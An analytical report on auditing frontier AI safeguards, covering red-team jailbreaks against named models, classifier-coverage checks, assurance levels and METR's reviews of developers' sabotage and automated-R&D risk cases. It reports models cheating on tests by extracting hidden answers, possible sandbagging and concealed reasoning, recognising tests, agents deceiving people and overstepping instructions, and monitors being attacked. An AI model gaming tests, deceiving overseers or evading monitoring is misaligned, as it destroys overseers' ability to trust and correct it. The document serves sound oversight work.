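*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Star in May 2026, described how UK AISI's red team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. This shows that a skilled attacker could get past the safeguards within a working day. It does not show how much those tips would help with a real attack, and a novice might have needed far longer.

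UK AISI tested Fable 5 a month later. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute was still adapting the attack when Anthropic released the model.

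Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They did not last that long on individual questions, but they did better on the long tasks that Anthropic considered most important for widespread abuse. The institute warned that its results were interim and that the hours did not measure Fable's relative robustness, because the institute had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. So the result does not show that Fable is safer than the ChatGPT model that took six hours to break.

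Anthropic's bug bounty provides evidence from a larger and more varied group. By 5 June its public competition had received about 100,000 attempts. However, participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which is weaker than Fable but has similar safeguards. To apply the public result to Fable, an auditor has to assume that the safeguards work equally well on both models. A separate private competition tested Fable itself.

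#### Who decides what counts as a break

Three days after Fable's release, the US government imposed export controls on it. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, the Department of Commerce reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended the model for everyone.

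Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. Its classifiers were set to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the Amazon researchers had got only requests within that margin through. Every other model that Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In about two weeks the company trained a new classifier to block the technique, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

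This evidence supports the narrow claim that the bypass did not give attackers Fable's most dangerous abilities. It also shows that Anthropic could repair a known fault in about two weeks, although the model was offline for most of that time. It does not show how long the repair would have taken if customers had still been using the model, or how well the classifier would work against a different technique.

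In another case, a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general, public information. The company may well have been right, but it was judging a test of its own product. Testers and developers should therefore agree on what counts as a successful attack before the test begins.

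Anthropic has proposed four criteria for rating the severity of a jailbreak, and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria are how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A third-party assessor could apply these criteria with the threat model's attacker in mind. For example, a jailbreak that takes great skill and works once in 100 attempts is a smaller problem if the attackers are novices.

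#### Astra

Four private red-teaming firms tested Astra's safeguards before its release in September 2026, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The firms had more visibility than customers and knew OpenAI's systems from earlier tests, which makes the result more impressive. But OpenAI's account of the testing omits how many hours the firms spent, so an outsider cannot compare their effort with an attacker's.

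OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks, and the company says it has mitigated them. The searches could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and part of the searching used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. An ordinary attacker would have neither advantage. Outsiders can't tell from the account whether the four firms would have found the same jailbreaks if OpenAI had not mitigated them first.

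SecureBio tested Astra's biological safeguards with BioTIER, its set of harmful and harmless requests. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. Astra's safeguards were therefore stricter, but they made it somewhat less useful. The roughly 17% of harmful requests that Astra did not refuse would not necessarily produce dangerous help, because unrefused answers vary in risk, as SecureBio noted in its earlier test of Sol. The refusal rate also does not measure how many hours an attacker would need to bypass the refusals.

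### How much a failed attack proves

A sceptic could say that failing to break a safeguard proves very little. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, so when other testers fail, they most likely lacked time, skill or luck. OpenAI itself expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type.

A developer only needs to claim that its safeguards will stop the specified attacker, not that they are unbreakable. If well-paid professionals with extra access fail to break the safeguards in 300 hours, a novice with the same information, less access and a few free weekends will probably fail too. Even when every attack fails, the number of trials limits how confident an auditor can be.

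If UK AISI breaks a safeguard in six hours, attackers with the same skill and access need at most about six hours. A developer whose threat model includes such attackers can no longer rely on that safeguard alone.

Neither result is good evidence about people who copy a jailbreak or use software to find one. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the hours experts need to find a jailbreak by hand are a poor measure of the effort an attacker needs.

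Fast repairs limit what these attackers can do, provided the harm takes a long time to carry out. Someone who needs a model's help for months gains little from a jailbreak that the developer blocks after two weeks, unless another one appears. But the developer cannot block a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and a careful attacker will not publish it. Continuous red-teaming helps only if the testers find the same weakness. Even a fast repair could come too late for attacks that need only a few answers and a few days, as some cyberattacks might. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

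The published results therefore offer some reassurance about lone novices but much less about the 50 groups, because those groups have a year and UK AISI's experts needed only hours. To argue that its safeguards would stop the groups, a developer would have to show that account bans and quick repairs would keep interrupting their work. Only the ChatGPT Agent and Fable tests produced a repair time, and neither repair concerned biology.

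## Verifying individual claims

Before relying on a red team's results against a classifier, an auditor has to establish that the classifier runs on all traffic to the model. The evidence for this claim can be anything from a signature to a mathematical proof.

### From a signature to a proof

The weakest evidence is a written assurance, a signed statement from the company that the claim is true. It has some value because a named person has to ask around before signing, and others can hold the company to it later. But readers can't detect a lie or an honest mistake from the statement alone. For example, an Anthropic employee who had never heard of the gap in the contractor conversations could have signed in good faith.

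In an interview, the auditor can ask who can switch the classifier off, for which users, and how anyone would notice. It helps to question the engineers who run the classifier separately from those who run the products, since differences between their accounts suggest where to look. Interviews fail if the staff have agreed on a story, or if the classifier's coverage has a gap that nobody present knows about.

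Documents include system designs, lists of exempted users and records of approvals. Those that staff wrote for their own use are harder to fake than a summary prepared for the auditor. But documents describe how the company meant the system to work. If an engineer disables the classifier during an outage and forgets to restore it, the design document will still show it as active.

Comparing the servers' count of answers with the classifier's count of checks can reveal unchecked answers only if separate systems produce the two counts. At Anthropic, the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the logging, so the number of logged conversations might have matched the number of checks. Billing records could also have missed the unchecked conversations if nobody billed the contractors. The servers' computing time would include those conversations, but it gives only a rough count.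 A dishonest company could also edit its logs or leave out a whole group of servers.

In a direct inspection, the auditor reads the live settings and follows a request through the system that serves customers. The auditor doesn't have to trust anyone's description, but sees only the servers that the company reveals, and only on that day. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying a model's weights out of a datacentre on a USB stick. That copy would run without the classifier, and the settings the auditor inspected would look the same.

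An auditor can also repeatedly send messages that the classifier should flag, using every known route and random times. By the rule of three, 300 messages would probably reveal a bypass that affects 1% of traffic, if they are a random sample of all traffic. Messages sent only from customer accounts are not a random sample, because they never reach the contractor platforms. The auditor also needs to see which part of the system stopped each message, because a refusal by the model can look like a block by the classifier. This method fails if the company recognises the auditor's accounts and treats them differently.

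The strongest evidence would be a technical proof that does not depend on trusting the company. The company would first publish a cryptographic commitment, roughly a tamper-evident fingerprint of its system. It could then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, showing that the fingerprinted classifier had checked it without revealing the conversation or how the classifier works. According to Brundage and colleagues, these proofs still need too much computation for practical use at this scale. Another approach is hardware attestation, in which a chip issues a signed record of the software it is running. Even a perfect proof covers only the answers that carry one, and a second set of servers could produce answers without proofs. Someone could also tamper with the chips or find an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

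An auditor with access to the stronger methods should still use the ones that take little effort. An employee who asks "do you mean the contractors as well?" may expose a gap that the auditor would miss in months of log analysis. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and rewards for people who report that a company has hidden something.

### Whether the tested system is the deployed one

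The auditor also has to establish which classifier and which model the claim refers to. A developer may have many versions of a model, including previews for partners, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even copies with identical weights can behave differently if the developer has changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives), the tools the model can use, the threshold at which a filter blocks an answer, or the rules that decide which model answers which user. Brundage and colleagues call such changes configuration drift, and warn that an audit of a test configuration may not apply to the product.

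The simplest way to identify a set of weights is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. If the file changes, so does the hash. The auditor has to compute it on the servers that answer customers, or the developer could supply the hash of one file and run another. Without that access, the auditor can put the same questions to the tested model and the public one many times and compare how often each answer comes up. These statistical signatures may reveal large changes to the weights, but researchers do not yet understand their limits well. They have hardly studied whether the same methods can detect a new system prompt or classifier, which is a serious gap for safeguard audits because a developer can weaken a classifier without changing the model.

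Auditors sometimes have good reason to test a version that customers never use. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied both the final version and a "railfree" one without the usual guardrails. Tests of an unguarded model help estimate how much harm could result if the safeguards failed, but not how likely they are to fail. If a report doesn't say which version produced each result, readers may mistake evidence about one question for evidence about the other.

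### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping findings up to date by reviewing each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and leave fast-changing settings to automated monitoring. Each certificate would state the model version, safety configuration and route of access it covers, and would lapse or be downgraded when one of these changed materially.

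For the classifier claim, an invented finding might read: "On 1 December, version 3 of the classifier checked every answer from version 4 of the model on the company's own servers. This finding lapses if either version changes, if the company adds a route to the model, or after 90 days." Deciding which changes matter is difficult. If every small update counted, the finding might lapse daily, but under a looser rule it could remain valid after an update that weakened the classifier. Auditors have no agreed standard for this yet.

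METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely to automate AI research or sustain themselves outside human control in the next six months. This conclusion assumed no major algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. METR's main measure was the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

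In June 2026, after the six months were over, METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. If the November finding had been set to lapse when a model passed 20 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it had lapsed.

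### OpenAI's assurances to METR

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 was an early case of an assessor openly relying on a developer's word. METR could test the model but could not see how OpenAI had trained it. If training had suppressed some of the model's abilities, or taught it to hide its reasoning, METR's results would have been misleading. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the results were sound. METR redacted the exact wording, so the public could not judge it. Sato, a METR team member, said in a LessWrong comment that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

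METR was more open three months later, when it published a summary of OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It said it had not verified them and was assuming they were true. The table lists some of the assurances, with stronger evidence an auditor could ask for.

| OpenAI's assurance | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|
| Relevant capabilities were not artificially suppressed | Training records, and an attempt to bring out hidden abilities by training the model further |
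| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The code and data that determined what training rewarded |
| No known evidence directly contradicts METR's core results | Internal test results and separate interviews with researchers |
| OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | Records of the model's permissions and its use inside the company |

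The third assurance is the hardest to replace, because it concerns what everyone at the company knows. METR itself read the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test), though it called this evidence weak. The checklist was still better than having none, because it showed readers what METR was assuming and recorded specific statements from OpenAI that could later turn out to be false.

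METR has since widened its questions from single models to whole companies. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) announced regular assessments of each developer, based partly on information METR requests from them. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from a METR questionnaire, so METR still relied on the company's word for some things. But OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents, but added that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade the monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

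METR has obtained such access for some tests. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises published in 2026. In the first, a METR staff member attacked part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In the second, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. A truthful assurance from either company that it monitored its agents would not have revealed these weaknesses to METR.

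### Four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it rests on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still assumes | What would probably come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with classifiers on and off; selected documents and key staff | The company's statements are largely true | Glaring faults |
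| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, and staff from several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence and cherry-picked results |
| AAL-3, high | Any model, system or decision, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment |
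| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware, and sites inspected without warning by several independent teams | Nobody has a wholly new method of evasion or an unknown way to break established cryptography | Deliberate deception, even by well-funded organisations |

A higher assurance level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, even if that conclusion is unfavourable. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

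At AAL-1, an auditor of the classifier claim could switch the classifier off in one product and see what changed, but would rely on the company's statements about other routes. An AAL-2 auditor would confirm that the tested system matched the deployed one, but could miss the contractor platforms if they were not in the sample. An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system and would probably find those platforms. AAL-4 addresses the possibility that the company built a route and is trying to hide it.

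In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and expected it to become practical by mid-2026. METR's exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI looked further inside a company than AAL-1 assessments usually do, but each lasted three weeks and covered one kind of safeguard. AAL-2 requires at least several months and a wider view of the company.

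Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000–600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for the largest developers, so the main obstacles are technical and organisational. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

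### Research needed for the upper levels

At the upper levels, auditors need to know that nobody has left out anything important. One approach is compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its chips. If the chips could do 100 units of work in a month and auditors can account for 97, any hidden training run that month used at most 3. For this to work, researchers need to develop "proof of training", a way to demonstrate that a given amount of computing went into a given model. But switching off a classifier uses no extra computing power, so auditors would still need whistleblowers and logs to discover it.

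Auditors also need to examine secrets without putting them at risk, a problem familiar from arms control. In one pilot, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute kept each side's material private during an evaluation. They used OpenMined's PySyft software and secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a chip. The pilot involved only small systems that were not in commercial use, and Brundage and colleagues say such methods must become much more efficient before they can work on frontier models.

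Continuous monitoring needs equipment that reports changes without leaking anything else. A data diode, for instance, lets information out of a datacentre but nothing in. It could confirm that the servers were still running an audited model and not training a new one. Companies could begin more simply, by stationing auditors in their offices, as American regulators do at the largest banks and nuclear plants.

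Independent teams would then have to attack these tools, because a company that could fake an attestation would gain more trust than it deserved. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to start pilots before the technology is complete so they can find out which methods fail at full scale.

### Access levels for evaluators

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches each to a phrase in the Code.

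| Access level | What evaluators receive | When it might suit | Phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model | "best practice" |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and substantial information | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
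| AL3, white-box | Full access to the model's internal workings, the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

They are right to treat time as a separate aspect of access, because even the deepest access is of limited use to evaluators without time to design a test for it. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

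The labels for access levels are not yet standard. Charnock and colleagues say black-box access may include a model's written reasoning, but a later paper that adopts their levels classifies access to the raw reasoning as grey-box. An auditor's report should therefore list what the company provided rather than rely on the label.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for deeper access, claiming that black-box testing amounts to "asking a machine whether it is safe". That is unfair to red-teamers, who observe what a model does and don't have to believe what it says. The argument is stronger for hidden triggers. If a model misbehaves only when it reads a certain phrase, testers who never type that phrase will see nothing wrong, but an analysis of the model's internals might reveal the trigger.

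White-box access to the model would be almost useless for checking the classifier claim, because the model's internals do not show which conversations pass through a separate program. The auditor needs server settings and traffic counts. Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so an auditor of safeguards may need less access to the model and more to the systems around it.

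### The security cost of access

Every outsider with access is another person whom an attacker could bribe, trick or hack. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, catalogued these dangers for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts and identified seven categories of risk:

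- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- tampering with the model
- jailbreaks
- accidental exposure
- stolen login credentials
- access that stays open after the evaluators have finished

Hurel and colleagues found no clear division between safe black-box access and dangerous white-box access. Someone who can only ask questions may still collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. Deeper access makes worse attacks possible, because a jailbreak ends with the session, while an intruder who can alter the model's weights or safety controls affects everyone who uses it afterwards.

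There is little evidence that evaluations have caused such harm. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come from evaluations. The closest example is Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network soon after the company gave it to approved outside researchers in 2023. Attackers do target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

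Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and supervised rooms for reading documents. Evaluators could also analyse a model's internals through a controlled interface that prevents them from copying the weights. All of this takes time from the company's staff, who may have no experience of it.

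How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. To verify that a classifier runs on all traffic, an auditor mostly needs counts and settings, and can do without users' conversations or the model's weights. Security would therefore be a weak reason for a company to withhold the counts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

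### Compliance reviews

An outsider can also verify whether a company keeps the promises in its safety framework. In 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues at GovAI proposed third-party compliance reviews to do this. Hurel and colleagues, citing this work, suggest that such reviews can improve compliance and reassure both the public and people inside the company.

A reviewer with dated records of OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra, for example, could confirm that the internal report came first, then the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, then the leadership's decision, all before the launch. Separate interviews could establish whether the group had time to read the report and whether anyone's objections were missing from the record. A reviewer at Anthropic in 2024 could have used similar records to find the tests that the company finished three days late.

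The reviewer accepts the framework as it stands and does not judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. A company could pass by loosening a rule shortly before the review, so the reviewer should state which version of the framework applied and what had changed since the previous review.

### Passing every check and still being unsafe

A critic could object that auditors will verify whatever is easiest. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company's classifier runs on all public traffic and blocks 99% of a test set, that the company encrypts its model weights, and that its staff finished every required test on time. The company's researchers could still be using a stronger, unreleased model with no classifier, which the auditor wouldn't check because nobody had made a claim about it.

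Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, examine what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. They add that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one conversation may still help with it if a program splits the task into steps that look harmless.

Checking facts also does little to expose bad reasoning. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, Anthropic gave it additional non-public material. METR still had significant criticisms of the argument's overall rigour and of how Anthropic had interpreted its results. An auditor could have confirmed every number in the argument without noticing these faults.

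An auditor could confirm that a model's rate of detected cheating had halved without knowing whether the model had become more honest or better at hiding its cheating. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but was reassured that the misbehaviour was open enough to catch. It warned that it might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

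The objection is a good reason not to add up verified claims into a score, but it doesn't justify verifying less, since a company that nobody checks can be unsafe and also wrong about its classifiers. Auditors should instead use the threat model to choose which claims to verify. For each step on the route to harm, they should ask which claim, if false, would let the attacker through, and start with that claim even if it is awkward to check. If the threat model includes people with contractor accounts, checking whether the classifier covers those accounts matters more than rerunning a benchmark.

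The auditor should then publish the unverified claims alongside the verified ones. For the imagined company, the list might include the claims that the classifier runs on all public traffic (verified from logs and server counts), that it runs on contractor traffic (accepted on the company's word), and that the unreleased model cannot reach the internet (not examined). Readers could then see that the auditor verified only one of the three claims on which the company's safety depends.

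## Judging the whole case for safety

After the claims have been sorted into verified and unverified, someone still has to decide whether, given their gaps, they support the developer's conclusion that the risk is low. METR has done this publicly several times since October 2025, mostly for Anthropic, either by criticising an argument Anthropic had written or by building its own case.

### The pilot review

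*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for duties the company might later have under its own policy. It covers the threat of an AI model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and describes nine routes by which this could happen. It also makes three general claims about Claude Opus 4: that it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

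METR worked on its review from August to October 2025. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also had Anthropic complete an assurance checklist, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account matched the checklist but was weak confirmation on its own.

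Written follow-up questions were more useful. One checklist item concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found evidence that it might not have been. The first answer had come from an internal miscommunication, and Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

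Anthropic's own staff found the mistake when they had to explain their answer to METR's question, so the method depended on Anthropic acting in good faith, as METR had assumed it would.

To reach an overall verdict, METR split Anthropic's case into 16 claims. For most of them, it asked whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and fully, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It called a problem "critical" only if the problem was likely to change the main conclusion.

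METR found no critical problems and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals. Anthropic had assumed that a model with hidden aims would have to reason in writing about how to hide them. METR thought that concealment could instead be a habit acquired in training, and that the model might also recognise tests without reasoning about them in writing. It considered this unlikely to lead to significant sabotage, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that would not apply to a much stronger model.

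Anthropic kept revising its report while METR reviewed it. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor. Readers got a better report, but they could not see how sound Anthropic's reasoning had been before METR's review.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

The next sabotage report, in February 2026, covered a more capable model. Anthropic considered the same kind of threat but left out one earlier route, leaks that damage the developer. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions.

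METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it said it was "uncertain" about one of the four claims that Anthropic's case rested on, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR knew of misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not searched for cheating in exactly the same way for both models. The cheating was not very serious in itself, but METR worried that tests which missed mild misbehaviour could also miss something worse.

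The tests also relied heavily on invented scenarios, some designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. METR expected that models could recognise such scenarios as artificial. Without a study of how often Opus 4.6 did so and how its behaviour then changed, its good conduct in the tests was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

Anthropic's private answers made METR more confident in some cases and less in others. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that rewarded seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had given those tasks a basic check by hand, which reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems with an experiment on covert side tasks, and said that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at them than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments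 in the report contained undetected errors.

METR was also more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence against obvious dangers, but not against covert sabotage.

This time METR published two reviews, one of the report it received on 11 February and one of the version Anthropic had revised by 3 March. The revisions resolved two significant problems and six minor ones. METR (2026) asks readers to use the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. Publishing both reviews largely fixes the pilot's weakness, since readers can now compare Anthropic's reasoning before and after the criticism.

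### What agreement shows

In both sabotage reviews, METR worked from Anthropic's threat model and mostly from Anthropic's data. A hypothetical example shows what such a review can add. Suppose a developer's report has a 20% chance of containing a serious reasoning error and, independently, a 10% chance of relying on a factual error that only the developer could discover. The chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. If a reviewer gets three-quarters of the reasoning errors corrected but takes the facts on trust, the chance of a reasoning error falls to 5%, and the chance of at least one fault falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%.

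That is a useful improvement, but more reviewers of this kind could not bring the figure below 10%, because they would all accept the same false fact. Five organisations that agree with a developer on this basis provide little more assurance than two. To go lower, somebody has to check the facts or collect new ones. METR did a little of this by pressing Anthropic on the chain of thought and drawing on its own tests of the company's models.

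A shared threat model creates the same difficulty. In both reviews, METR accepted that the overall risk of sabotage was low if every route Anthropic had listed carried little risk. If Anthropic had overlooked a route, both would have been wrong. METR did question the assumptions behind the list. It wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion about Opus 4.6 would need revisiting if another major AI developer began using Claude at scale, since the model might then have more opportunity for sabotage than it had at Anthropic. But neither review was meant to find harms outside the list, such as Mythos 5 mistaking a real environment for a simulation.

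A reviewer's agreement also means more if the reviewer would have objected to a false claim. There is some evidence that METR would have, because it published its doubts alongside its agreement and declined to endorse one of the claims Anthropic was relying on. METR's review of Anthropic's next argument was a better test of its willingness to object.

### A conclusion without an adequate argument

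Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also considered the danger that a model might automate research and development, in AI or in another field, and so bring about a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, in three steps:

1. Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. AI research, the field Anthropic understands best, is an early proxy for other fields.
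3. The risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

The first step depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule anything out. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in this evidence.

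The survey's most damaging flaw was its choice of answers. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which an employee would have ticked whether they put the chance at 40% or 0.1%. Even if all 16 respondents had ticked it without hesitation, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

Three employees first answered that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the employees who had given the reassuring answer, so the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

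Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no usable answer.

METR had smaller complaints about the wording. The key question was in a table introduced as about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards a low answer. Because of its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR also doubted that people can judge such effects well, especially for a model they have not used for long.

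Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic gave no explicit reason to think that AI research would be automated before fields such as weapons research. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted to see the case for it. Second, progress could become dangerously fast without full automation, for example if AI systems did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

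#### What changed in the updated review

On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. In the original, METR judged the report as it stood. In the update, it took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and dropped one significant problem, the miscounted employee, and one minor problem. Fixing the count made the summary accurate but did not make the survey any stronger, so METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. As with Opus 4.6, METR asks readers to use the original.

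#### What the conclusion was still worth

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it wrote that it would "likely disagree" if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there was no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. Public use is better evidence here than it was for sabotage, because scientists would probably notice and talk about a model that could do their jobs.

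But nobody had that evidence when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic knew more than it published, and privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this information meaningful but not sufficient. The release turned out to carry little of this risk, but the published argument had not shown that it would.

Someone who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 was about to automate science can rely on METR's agreement, but someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic's process for the next model should give more weight to the failed argument. The company can apply a sound argument's method again, whereas months of uneventful use of a model are mostly evidence about that model. METR's review explicitly did not cover Claude Mythos Preview. If a developer kept releasing models on inadequate arguments and learned each time from experience that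 the model was safe, the first dangerous model would look no different from the others on the day of its release.

### An independent case across four companies

METR itself chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report*, also published in May 2026. It asked whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covers 16 February to 16 March.

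Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company on which non-public facts METR could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four.

METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results. For means, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of what agents did for them. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. For motive, METR collected incidents from the companies, public documents and its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped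 their instructions to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

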